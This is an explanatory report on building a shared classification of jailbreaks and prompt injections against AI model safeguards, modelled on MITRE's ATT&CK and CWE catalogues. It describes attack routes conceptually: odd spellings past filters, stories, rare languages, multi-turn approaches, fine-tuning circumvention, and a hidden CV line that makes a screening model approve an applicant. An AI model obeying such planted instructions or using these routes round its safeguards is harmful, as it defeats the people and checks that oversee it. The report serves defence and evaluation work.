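# Building a shared classification of attacks on AI model safeguards

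## What is being classified and who needs the classification

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop those models from giving harmful help, such as writing malware or planning an attack with a biological agent. Anything meant to do this is a safeguard, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have made many lists of jailbreaks and related attacks, and the lists do not match. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) found more than a dozen taxonomies, sets of defined classes with rules for assigning cases to them. Some sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model, others by the route the text takes to reach it, and others by the damage. None of the more than twenty public datasets the paper surveyed used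 a standard set of categories. Ordinary software security already has shared catalogues for comparable purposes, such as ATT&CK for the behaviour of intruders and CWE for types of software flaw.

### Safeguards on a deployed model

A publicly available model normally has several safeguards. Trained refusal is part of the model itself. After training the model to predict text, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better, which teaches it, among other things, to decline dangerous requests. System instructions are text that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, places before the user's message to state what the model is for and what it must avoid. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check the user's message and the model's answer and can block either. In account monitoring,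 the company searches its logs after a conversation for signs of misuse and may suspend the customer.

Anthropic uses classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Access controls determine who can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a small group of trusted partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Classifiers can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones, so Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

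An attacker can target any of these layers. Unusual spelling may get a request past an input filter even though the model still understands it. A story or a false claim of authority targets the trained refusal, while text that looks like an official instruction competes with the system instructions. An answer in an odd format may get past the output filter. An attacker who splits a task between accounts is trying to avoid the monitoring. One trick may also defeat two layers at once. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that filters can fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

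Sources differ on what counts as a safeguard. *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses "guardrails" for policies, system messages and classifiers that operate while the model is in use, which excludes trained refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, puts refusal training in one group of mitigations and automated detection in another. The definition affects whether an attack counts as a success. If a prompt gets past the trained refusal but the output filter blocks the answer, the attack has succeeded against the model and failed against the product. A reported jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were active.

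### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

In a prompt injection, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so, although the applicant has no direct access to the recruiter's system. David C attributes the problem to the way language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from material to read.

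People have long mixed up the two terms. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained about it in March 2024, and specialists still relate them in different ways:

- Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its aim, getting round the model's own safety training, and a prompt injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. If someone makes a support bot recommend a competitor, that is an injection but no jailbreak. A role-play trick on a model without any system instructions is a jailbreak but no injection. Many attacks are both.
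- NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, so in its glossary the identity of the attacker counts as well as the aim.
- *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) presents the two as successive steps of one intrusion. Injection brings the attacker's text in, and a jailbreak then frees the model from its constraints.

The definition by aim and method is the most useful for sorting cases because it lets an analyst record an attack as both a jailbreak and an injection. For example, a hidden line on a web page that makes a model write malware is a jailbreak by aim and an injection by method.

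An attacker can also get forbidden help by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker trains the model further until it stops refusing plain requests for such help, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This requires control over the model, either through a developer's public fine-tuning service or because the developer has published the weights. A downloaded copy also lacks the developer's filters and account monitoring.

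Using AI to attack something else is a separate matter. When a criminal has a model write ransomware, the victim is a hospital or a firm, and the break-in belongs in a catalogue of intrusions such as ATT&CK. Anthropic points out that legitimate security testers also write exploits and break into systems as their daily work, and that only context (who is asking, and with whose permission) separates the harmful case. A criminal may jailbreak the model first, but if the model helps testers, a criminal who passes for one can get its help without a jailbreak.

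### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, harm, incident

Security staff distinguish between these five words. The table applies them to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that store their data in a database, and to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that Damianakis and Psounis list as a working exploit of prompt injection. The web shop is invented, as are the harm and the incident in the EchoLeak column.

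| Term | Meaning | A web shop | An office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of flaw that can make a system attackable | A program pastes visitors' text into database commands | A model does not separate instructions from material to read |
| Vulnerability | One particular flaw in one particular product | The search box in one version of the shop's software | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, number CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE list |
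| Attack | A deliberate attempt to make a system do what its owner wants to prevent | A visitor types text that the database runs as a command | An outsider plants text that leads the assistant to pass on data |
| Harm | Damage to people, organisations or property | Thieves obtain customers' card numbers | A competitor obtains a firm's confidential files |
| Incident | A particular event, at a known time, that caused harm or could have | The theft from that shop one night in March | That firm's loss of files on one day |

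Writers on jailbreaks use these words loosely. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls jailbreaks vulnerabilities. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares them to exploiting a vulnerability, which makes them attacks. The newsletter's usage fits the table better because a jailbreak is something a person does, while the flaw it relies on, such as a filter that handles one language badly, exists whether or not anyone uses it.

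The comparison with software does not extend to repairs. Programmers can permanently fix an SQL injection vulnerability by using commands that prevent the database from treating a visitor's text as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a permanent fix, because the weakness lies in how the models work. A vendor can block one method of attack on one product, but the same weakness remains in every other product built on a language model.

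An attack can also occur without causing harm. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that none of the possible Fable 5 jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. A database that records only harms would omit these jailbreaks.

### Five users

The right classification depends on who will use it. A red team, the people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults, has to decide which kinds of attack to try next. It cannot try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a text of only 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take about 10<sup>250</sup> forms. Small changes to known attacks produce only similar attacks, so the team needs a list of kinds that really differ.

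An engineer building a filter needs to know what a group of attacks has in common that a program can detect. A class defined by a single phrase is too narrow because, as David C warns, attackers can reword the phrase endlessly. A class that is too broad catches innocent users. When Anthropic trained a classifier against one reported way round Fable 5's safeguards, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

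An analyst reporting an incident needs to know whether anyone has reported it before, and finding out depends on whether earlier reporters filed it under the same name. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member firms exchange such reports, but it groups jailbreaks and data poisoning in a single category of "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes further problems for outside researchers, including reporting channels that differ between developers and developers who dispute the severity of the reports they receive.

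An evaluator comparing models must make sure each model faced the same attacks, and a fair mix of them. The cost of breaking a model can vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four models under identical conditions in July 2026. Two broke for under $300 each, while for the other two FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) below an estimated $14,000. The mix matters because, as Hong and colleagues found, most public resources contain too many early, single-message attacks, so a model trained to resist those will look safer than it is. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops benchmarks, plans to cover every branch of its taxonomy for this reason.

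An official reading a safety report has to judge whether a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Anthropic spoke of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to CNAS, the administration described a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, denied that it described a bypass at all. Willison (2026) quotes her view that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests to repair faulty code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the commerce secretary confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's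 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

That dispute was partly about facts and partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which supports Moussouris, though it is a company's evidence about its own product. By Moussouris's account, Fable 5 refused one wording of the task and accepted another, so the researchers obtained something that the filters had been blocking. Anthropic places that help inside its safety margin, outside the dangerous core. Obtaining it was a jailbreak if a safeguard is "meant to withhold" everything it is set to block, but not if only the dangerous core counts. Anthropic's own scheme counts it as a minor jailbreak. A taxonomy has to settle that point in its definition. It would still leave open how bad a given jailbreak is, and Anthropic and its partners are drafting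 a separate scale for that.

### One attack, three headings

In a hypothetical case, someone wants help that a model's developer forbids. They approach the subject over several turns of conversation, set the request inside a story, and write part of it in a rarely used language, and the model gives the help.

Three analysts receive the transcript and describe the case correctly, but each files it under a different category. The first, who maintains filters, notices that the input filter missed the passage in the rare language and files the case under translation. The second, who studies how people persuade models to comply, files it under role-play because the story made the request look like fiction. The third compares the messages one by one, finds that the model would not have refused any of them in isolation, and files the case under multi-turn attacks.

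The existing taxonomies would not bring the three analysts to the same answer. NIST's list includes all three answers, but in different parts. It puts role-play among attacks that set a model's other aims, such as following instructions, against its safety training. It puts translation into a less common language under attacks that use input the model can process but its safety training did not cover. It lists the gradual multi-turn attack under automated red teaming, which concerns how attackers produce their prompts. Hong and colleagues group translation with disguises such as codes and ciphers, list multi-turn manipulation separately, and state that their units are "not mutually exclusive". Damianakis and Psounis treat the spread over several turns as delivery, which their classes do not cover, and label each turn by itself, so their scheme has no heading for the third analyst's answer.

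If all three analysts report to the same database, an engineer who searches it for attacks in rare languages will find only one of the three reports, and an official who counts entries may count one attack as three. An evaluator who tests one example from each heading could miss the attack, because a model may resist the story, the language and the slow approach separately but fail when they are combined.

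## How MITRE's catalogue of intruder behaviour became a standard

ATT&CK began as an internal tool at MITRE, an American non-profit that runs cybersecurity programmes, some for the US government. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX (Fort Meade Experiment) in a working part of its corporate network. Researchers there assumed that intruders had already got in, and looked for better ways to detect them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes regular exercises in which one team imitated known groups of intruders while another searched the network's records for their traces.

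The main measure of success was the answer to the question "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Answering it required a list of that behaviour. The attacking team wrote its scenarios from the list, and the defending team used the same list to record what it could detect. To be useful in an exercise, an entry had to describe something the attackers could act out and the defenders could look for.

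MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013. It covered only networks of Windows computers, and MITRE used and refined it internally until releasing it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE added Mac and Linux computers and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

The catalogue for enterprise systems, meaning ordinary company networks and cloud services, had 219 techniques by April 2018 and later 266. The number fell to 156 in July 2020 because MITRE had turned many techniques into sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) lists 272 sub-techniques. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Counting techniques and sub-techniques together, the catalogue grew from 96 entries to 428 in 2020 and 706 in 2026.

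The tactics changed far less. Strom and colleagues expected this, since intruders keep the same goals while their methods change. MITRE split one new tactic, Collection, from an existing one because gathering data and carrying it out of the network happen at different times and leave different traces. It added another, Impact, in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had shown that not every intruder wants to steal information. The number of tactics last changed in 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion.

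### What the catalogue links together

ATT&CK lists attack techniques and records who has used each one, with which software, and what a defender can do about it. The table gives the main types of entry, which MITRE calls objects, and the number of each for enterprise systems in version 20. Most of the examples involve stealing login data.

| Object | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
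| Tactic | The intruder's immediate goal | Credential Access: getting hold of passwords and other login data | 15 |
| Technique | A way of reaching that goal | OS Credential Dumping: copying login data out of the operating system | 227 |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the technique | Copying the data from the memory of one particular Windows process | 479 |
| Group | A set of intruders that analysts track under a name | APT28 | 178 |
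| Software | Malware, or an ordinary tool that intruders also use | Mimikatz | 842 |
| Campaign | A set of related intrusions over a limited period | An AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems | 57 |
| Mitigation | A type of measure that can stop a technique | Network Segmentation: dividing a network into separate parts | 44 |
| Detection strategy | A general approach to noticing a technique | Comparing access to sensitive memory with access to system settings | 703 |
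| Analytic | A concrete check for one kind of system | A search through the logs of Windows machines | 1,770 |

The links let a reader start from any of these objects. A company that fears APT28 can look up the techniques the group has used, then the mitigations for each one. Each link between a group and a technique needs a reference to a published source so that users can check it.

A procedure is a group's particular way of carrying out a technique, and one procedure can involve several techniques. Strom and colleagues give the example of malware that communicates with its operator over the web's usual protocol but through an unusual port, a numbered channel on the computer. An analyst files this under both Web Protocols and Non-Standard Port because defenders detect the two features in different ways. The same rule would have helped the three analysts who each filed the same jailbreak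 under a different category, one under translation, one under role-play and one under multi-turn attacks. Each could have recorded all three features, and a search for any of them would have found the case, but the rule would not have helped an analyst who noticed only one feature. MITRE also tells analysts to record a technique only if the report states it or nothing else could explain what happened.

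In October 2025, version 18 of ATT&CK replaced each technique's free-text passage on detection with objects called detection strategies and analytics. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 691 strategies for enterprise systems, the same as the number of techniques and sub-techniques in that release. Each strategy has its own version number, so MITRE can revise the detection advice without changing the description of the attack. MITRE had already converted mitigations from text to objects in 2019. ATT&CK was widely used well before version 18, so a new catalogue could start with plain text on detection and add the structure later.

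### Three design principles

Strom and colleagues name three ideas behind the catalogue: taking the attacker's perspective, following observed use, and keeping to a middle level of abstraction.

Taking the attacker's perspective means naming entries after what an intruder does and why. Many other security models start from what the defender wants to protect, or score how severe a flaw is. An analyst with a single alert often has little idea what it is part of. If the alert is labelled with a technique and its tactic, the analyst knows what the intruder may be trying to achieve and can look for related steps.

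Observed use means that entries come mainly from public reports about real intrusions. MITRE accepts security companies' reports, conference talks, malware samples and even social media posts if it considers the source reliable, but no leaked or classified material. The rule is looser than it sounds. The original edition by Strom and colleagues distinguishes four grades of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe real use of the technique.
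- Reported, non-public: the technique is publicly known, but the evidence of its use is not.
- Underreported: intruders are probably using the technique, but reports are missing, for instance because the sources are sensitive.
- Unreported: no source describes real use. Techniques that red teams have published can fall into this grade.

MITRE can admit a technique on any of these grades, using its judgement for the last two. It accepts red-team research because intruders often adopt published methods.

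The middle level lies between two kinds of model that already existed. Higher-level models, such as the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divide a whole intrusion into a few stages. They explain the course of an attack but not which events a defender should look for. Lower-level databases describe individual exploits and malware samples precisely, but they contain too many to plan a defence around each one. A technique is meant to be specific enough to match with a defence and general enough to outlast a particular tool. SQL injection, for example, has no entry of its own because defenders detect and prevent its many variants in much the same way. MITRE treats it as one way of carrying out the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application.

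### Use in reports and use in daily defence

ATT&CK's names are easy to find in security documents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises analysts to map their raw data to ATT&CK techniques when writing up threats. An Australian government sponsor had MITRE map techniques to the country's Information Security Manual, according to the *2025 Impact Report* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs. In January 2026 the centre published a similar mapping for a list of cloud security measures. Its partners include the banks Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase (MITRE, 2026). Researchers also use the catalogue, and *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) mentions an earlier review that sorted 50 research contributions by how they used it.

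A mapping in a report takes an analyst some time but changes nothing on a network, so the products that companies run every day are better evidence of ATT&CK's use. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined products that watch company computers for signs of an intrusion. These products still rely largely on rules, which are searches that an analyst has written for a known kind of behaviour. In October 2022 the researchers collected the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Apart from simple lists of blocked addresses, nearly all the rules carried an ATT&CK label, with 867 labelled rules in Carbon Black, 911 in Splunk and 473 in Elastic. When a labelled rule raises an alarm, the person on duty sees the ATT&CK technique next to it.

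This is real daily use, though it leaves out much of the catalogue. Each product had rules for only 48% to 55% of the techniques, and for about a quarter when the researchers excluded low- and medium-risk rules. Some techniques take place outside the company's network, where the product cannot observe them, and others look too much like normal work. The rules were also concentrated on certain techniques, with Carbon Black having 142 for a single one. More than two years after MITRE introduced sub-techniques, vendors did not commonly use them as labels. The vendors had thus adopted the middle level of ATT&CK, the techniques, and only some of its entries.

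Surveys are less informative, and their figures date from 2020. Virkud and colleagues cite one in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed. In research that McAfee, a security company, published with the University of California, Berkeley, 87% of respondents agreed that adopting ATT&CK's cloud section would improve their organisation's security. Nearly half found ATT&CK hard to use because it did not work well with their security products. This complaint is the more useful result, because it concerns daily use, while the 87% measures an expectation and comes from a company that sold security products. In *Using MITRE ATT&CK® as an Operational Framework*, a sponsored guide from the training organisation SANS, Crowley (2026), a consultant to security teams, finds that practitioners understand ATT&CK well enough but still struggle to work with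 it. He also points out that a vendor can attach technique names to its product without proving that the product detects anything.

### Tests built on the catalogue

Public tests gave vendors a reason to adopt ATT&CK's terms and gave customers a way to check vendors' claims. MITRE started the tests, called the ATT&CK Evaluations, in 2018, by Crowley's account. Vendors take part voluntarily. For each round, MITRE selects known groups of intruders and rebuilds their methods step by step from public reports, then carries out the attack on a test network and records what each product detects. Each step has an ATT&CK label, so vendors and customers read the results in the catalogue's terms. Vendors soon used the results as advertising. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, 12 of which advertised their Evaluations results.

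Participation in MITRE's evaluations later fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in 2025, saying that they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, added that the evaluations took a great deal of vendors' staff time, that MITRE had perhaps made the test too hard, and that a yearly forum in which vendors helped to set its aims had lapsed. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the tests "vendor theater". MITRE's own Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, attributes changes in participation to the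 natural rhythm of the programme, but this does little to explain three consecutive declines.

The results had also become hard to interpret. MITRE does not rank the products or give them an overall score, so vendors calculated their own. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect result, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100% by counting steps that their products had recorded without raising an alarm. Because MITRE announces the intruders in advance, vendors could also prepare for them. Techzine reports that in 2024, when MITRE added harmless activity as a distraction, some vendors set their products to raise alarms about almost everything. A real security team could not work with such settings. By 2025 the remaining vendors' average detection rate was close to 100%, so buyers could learn little from it about how the vendors differed.

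The vendors stopped taking part in MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations but kept using the catalogue. In *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) announced Microsoft's withdrawal while praising the tests for having improved the company's products.

Security teams can also run smaller tests on their own networks. Atomic Red Team is a free collection of short tests for individual ATT&CK techniques. Crowley recommends it for checking whether detection rules work but warns that it does not suit attacks in which several steps build on each other. MITRE's own program Caldera, which it uses in the Evaluations, imitates an intruder's behaviour automatically. Outsiders could build such tools because every technique has a fixed identifier they can attach a test to.

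### What would carry over to attacks on safeguards

Strom and colleagues attribute ATT&CK's reception to its basis in real threat data and to two uses that shaped it from the start: imitating attackers and measuring how much defenders can detect. They created the catalogue, so they may not be impartial, and a single success cannot show which cause mattered most. It is still possible to ask whether a catalogue of jailbreaks could reproduce each likely cause.

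Free access is the easiest part of ATT&CK's approach to copy. Anyone can consult it without paying, and vendors can build its terms into their products. But free access is not enough by itself, since none of the many published jailbreak taxonomies has become a standard.

Machine-readable data is nearly as easy to provide. MITRE publishes the whole catalogue in STIX, a standard format in which security programs exchange information about threats, and keeps retired entries in the data so that old references still work. Deciding where to put the labels is harder for safeguards. In the products that Virkud and colleagues studied, an analyst attaches a technique to a written rule. Trained refusal and classifiers that learn from thousands of examples have no such rules, so developers would have to label their test prompts, training examples and reports of misuse instead. These labels would be useful,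 but unlike someone reviewing an alarm from Splunk, someone reviewing a blocked message would not automatically see one.

A two-sided exercise also carries over well to AI safeguards. AI developers already have people who attack their models and people who build the filters, and a common list of attacks would let the filter builders record which ones they can stop. FMX had the advantage that both teams worked for MITRE on a network it controlled. An outside red team testing a commercial model often sees only an answer or a refusal and cannot tell which safeguard was responsible. The developer therefore has to either run the exercise itself or share its records with the testers.

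The public record of incidents is the hardest part of ATT&CK to reproduce. Across all its parts, version 20 describes 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, mostly from published reports. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of intrusions never become public. Many still do, because the victim, the security company it hires and other companies that find the same malware can all report an intrusion. A jailbreak of a commercial model usually leaves traces only in the developer's logs. The person who obtained the forbidden help has no reason to report it, and there may be no victim who notices. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange reports among themselves, but a public catalogue cannot cite those. Named groups are also harder to establish if the attackers are individual customers who can replace their accounts. Without named groups, a catalogue lacks the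 links that let ATT&CK users assess how well a defence would hold against a particular opponent.

In the 2020 revision of their MITRE paper, Strom and colleagues added a warning that applying their method often does not produce an ATT&CK model. One case is when there is little or no information about real attackers, either because nobody collects it or because no attackers are active. Their example is building control systems, for which a catalogue might consist largely of theory and red-team results. The other case is when the attacks do not concern computer networks, as with AMITT, a catalogue of misinformation campaigns that the Credibility Coalition built with MITRE's method. MITRE considers both kinds of catalogue valid and potentially useful, but does not count them as ATT&CK models.

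A catalogue of jailbreaks resembles both cases. Attackers are active, but much of the public knowledge about their methods comes from researchers, and the target is a model's behaviour rather than a network. Such a catalogue can use ATT&CK's structure and its middle level, but some entries may not describe anything attackers are known to do. It could therefore give each entry one of the four grades of evidence from the 2018 edition. An attack that a developer has publicly described in a case of misuse would count as reported, and one known only from a laboratory experiment would count as unreported. An engineer with time to defend against only a few attacks could then start with those that someone has used.

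## How the catalogue of software weaknesses became a standard

MITRE also publishes CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), the catalogue of types of software flaw. It grew out of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list MITRE launched in 1999 that gives each known vulnerability its own number. MITRE's analysts sorted the CVE entries into rough groups such as buffer overflow, bad authentication and denial of service.

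Rough groups were good enough for counting. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) used them to show that buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, were the most common type every year until 2005, when flaws in web applications overtook them. But the groups were too coarse for companies whose products search code for mistakes.

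### What the makers of code-checking tools needed

A code-checking tool examines a program's source code for security flaws. Good tools of this kind were new in the mid-2000s, and buyers had no common list of flaws for comparing them. *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007) pointed out that buffer overflows and cross-site scripting each have many variants, and a tool has to identify all of them. Two tools could both advertise that they found buffer overflows yet find different variants.

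In 2005 MITRE reworked its groups for a NIST project that tested such tools. The result was a working draft by MITRE's Steve Christey called PLOVER (Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers). According to MITRE's *History*, it sorted over 1,500 real vulnerabilities, each identified by its CVE number, into 290 types. Christey started with flaws in real products and grouped those that came from the same kind of mistake. Martin and colleagues thought that earlier classifications had either covered a narrow technical field or stayed theoretical, and so missed much of what went wrong in actual products.

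MITRE took about six months to turn PLOVER into the first draft of CWE, which it released in 2006. The draft combined about 300 types from PLOVER with over 90 from CLASP, a secure development method from the company Secure Software, and over 110 from Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a taxonomy from the tool maker Fortify. It also drew on thirteen other public sources. After MITRE merged the sources, the draft had almost 500 weaknesses, and by December 2006 the list had over 600 entries.

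The owners of the rival taxonomies joined the project. More than forty organisations took part, including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Sixteen, among them Fortify and Secure Software, agreed to give MITRE their unpublished knowledge on condition that MITRE published only the merged result. MITRE also published tables mapping each source taxonomy's categories to CWE, so people who had used CLASP could convert their old labels.

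This is a useful precedent for the dozen or more jailbreak taxonomies, but the tool makers also had a commercial reason to cooperate. NIST was building test programs with known weaknesses, sorted by CWE type, and adding correct code that closely resembled the flawed code to count false alarms. Vendors could declare which CWE entries their tools covered, and buyers could check those claims. Developers of AI models would have a similar reason to adopt a shared list if evaluators used it to organise their tests.

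### One weakness at four levels

Version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). They include hardware flaws, which MITRE added in 2020, and a few entries for language models. MITRE arranges them on four levels, from the most abstract to the most specific. The table follows cross-site scripting through these levels. This weakness ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). In cross-site scripting, a website displays text from one visitor without making it harmless, and code hidden in the text runs in another visitor's browser.

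| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A weakness so abstract that no entry stands above it | Improper Neutralization (CWE-707): a program passes on data without making it harmless |
| Class | An abstract weakness, usually independent of any language or technology | Injection (CWE-74): the data goes to another component, which may treat part of it as a command |
| Base | A more specific weakness, typical of a group of languages or technologies | Cross-site Scripting (CWE-79): the other component is a visitor's browser |
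| Variant | A weakness described in close detail, usually for one language or technology | Basic XSS (CWE-80): the website lets through the characters that mark the start of a script |

MITRE distinguishes the levels roughly by how many of five dimensions an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, programming language and resource. A base weakness usually specifies two or three, and a variant three to five. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* advises analysts to use a base or variant entry whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more precise fits.

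Some vulnerabilities involve several weaknesses. CWE describes these with composites, which are sets of weaknesses that must all be present together, and chains, in which one weakness leads to the next. Christey (2006) had already observed in *PLOVER* that existing schemes treated every vulnerability as a single fault, although many combine several and could fit into two or more categories. He called such cases "good stress testers for any classification scheme". The jailbreak that combined a slow approach, a story and a rare language would be such a case. Under ATT&CK's rule, an analyst would give it three labels, one for each technique. A composite entry would also record that the attack works only when all three are combined.

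CWE also offers several views, which are selections of entries arranged for particular readers. The Research View arranges every weakness under ten pillars, with cross-site scripting under Injection, which is itself under Improper Neutralization. The Developer View has about 400 weaknesses in only two levels, and it lists cross-site scripting with SQL injection under a heading about neutralising data. Another view sorts all the weaknesses into 22 groups for research on trends. A fourth contains the roughly 130 weaknesses most common in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds severity scores and CWE entries to CVE records.

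Cross-site scripting keeps the same number and definition in every view of the catalogue, so a developer and a statistician can combine their data even if they use different views. A catalogue of jailbreaks could likewise offer a detailed list for engineers who build filters and a few broad headings for officials who read safety reports.

### Outcomes in place of causes

To map a vulnerability, an analyst should choose the CWE entry that describes its cause, but analysts often chose one that described the outcome. Christey had already found the same problem in the field's vocabulary. People spoke of "denial of service" as a flaw, but it is a result, such as a crash, that many different flaws can cause. "Buffer overflow" could mean the programmer's mistake, the overlong input an attacker sends, or the resulting damage to memory.

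CVE descriptions encourage this error because they mostly describe what an attacker can do. In an invented example from MITRE's guidance, an attacker without an account can read sensitive data and run commands with full administrator rights. The record's opening words give the cause as an "insecure direct object reference", which means that the program lets users specify the item they want without checking whether they may have it. An analyst might instead pick an entry about authentication or privileges, but "unauthenticated attacker" only describes who can attack, and "full admin rights" only describes what they gain.

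Despite the field's long practice, people still confuse a vulnerability with its underlying weakness. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said that telling the two apart is one of the biggest challenges for new members of the community.

Jailbreak taxonomies face the same confusion. "Malware generation" is an outcome and "role-play" is something the attacker does, but neither explains why the safeguard failed. It would be easy to copy CWE's separation of outcome, attacker action and cause, but harder to require a cause for every case. A programmer can usually point to the faulty code, but when a model refuses a plain request and grants it inside a story, its developer may only be able to guess why.

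### Entries that are too broad

The other common error was to choose an entry that fits almost anything. Improper Input Validation (CWE-20) is the best-known case. Analysts used it when a report contained little information or when a program had checked its input but then converted it wrongly. Such a label is loosely correct, but an engineer cannot use it to work out what to repair.

Some analysts even mapped CVE records to a category, which in CWE was only a heading for a set of related weaknesses. MITRE declared such mappings incorrect in 2019. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2019), its staff corrected several thousand wrongly mapped CVE records that year.

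NIST and MITRE also removed detail when they processed the data. NVD analysts normally chose from the view with 130 weaknesses and marked anything else "NVD-CWE-Other". MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that when MITRE calculated its yearly Top 25 list, it replaced each more precise mapping with the nearest broader entry in that view and dropped mappings that had none. An exact variant supplied by a vendor could therefore be counted as a broader weakness.

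Experts can recover some of the detail. The CWE Root Cause Mapping Benchmark's *Top25 2022, 2023 EDA* compares mappings from the Top 25 data before and after expert review. The number of different labels rose from 242 to 481, including a few that are not CWE entries. The reviewers marked 7.4% of the mappings as lacking information and 5.1% as "unsure".

### Labels, vendors and a working group

In February 2024, with version 4.14, MITRE put a label under the title of every entry to state whether analysts may use it for mapping. There are four:

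- Allowed: analysts can use the entry for real vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting has this label.
- Allowed with review: analysts should first read the notes on the entry carefully.
- Discouraged: analysts should not use the entry. Improper Input Validation has this label.
- Prohibited: analysts must not use the entry. This applies to headings.

The ban on headings was five years old by then, but analysts now see it when they choose an entry. The word "category" remained a problem because people confused it with "class", the name of a level. MITRE replaced it with "grouping" in October 2026, and companies have to update any software that reads the new format. Anyone naming the levels of a new catalogue should avoid words that mean the same thing in ordinary speech.

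Also in 2024, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat, Rapid7, CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and HSSEDI, a federally funded research centre, set up the Root Cause Mapping Working Group. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024), the group's tasks are to find out why accurate mapping is difficult, work out how CWE's structure should change, and develop tools that make mapping easier.

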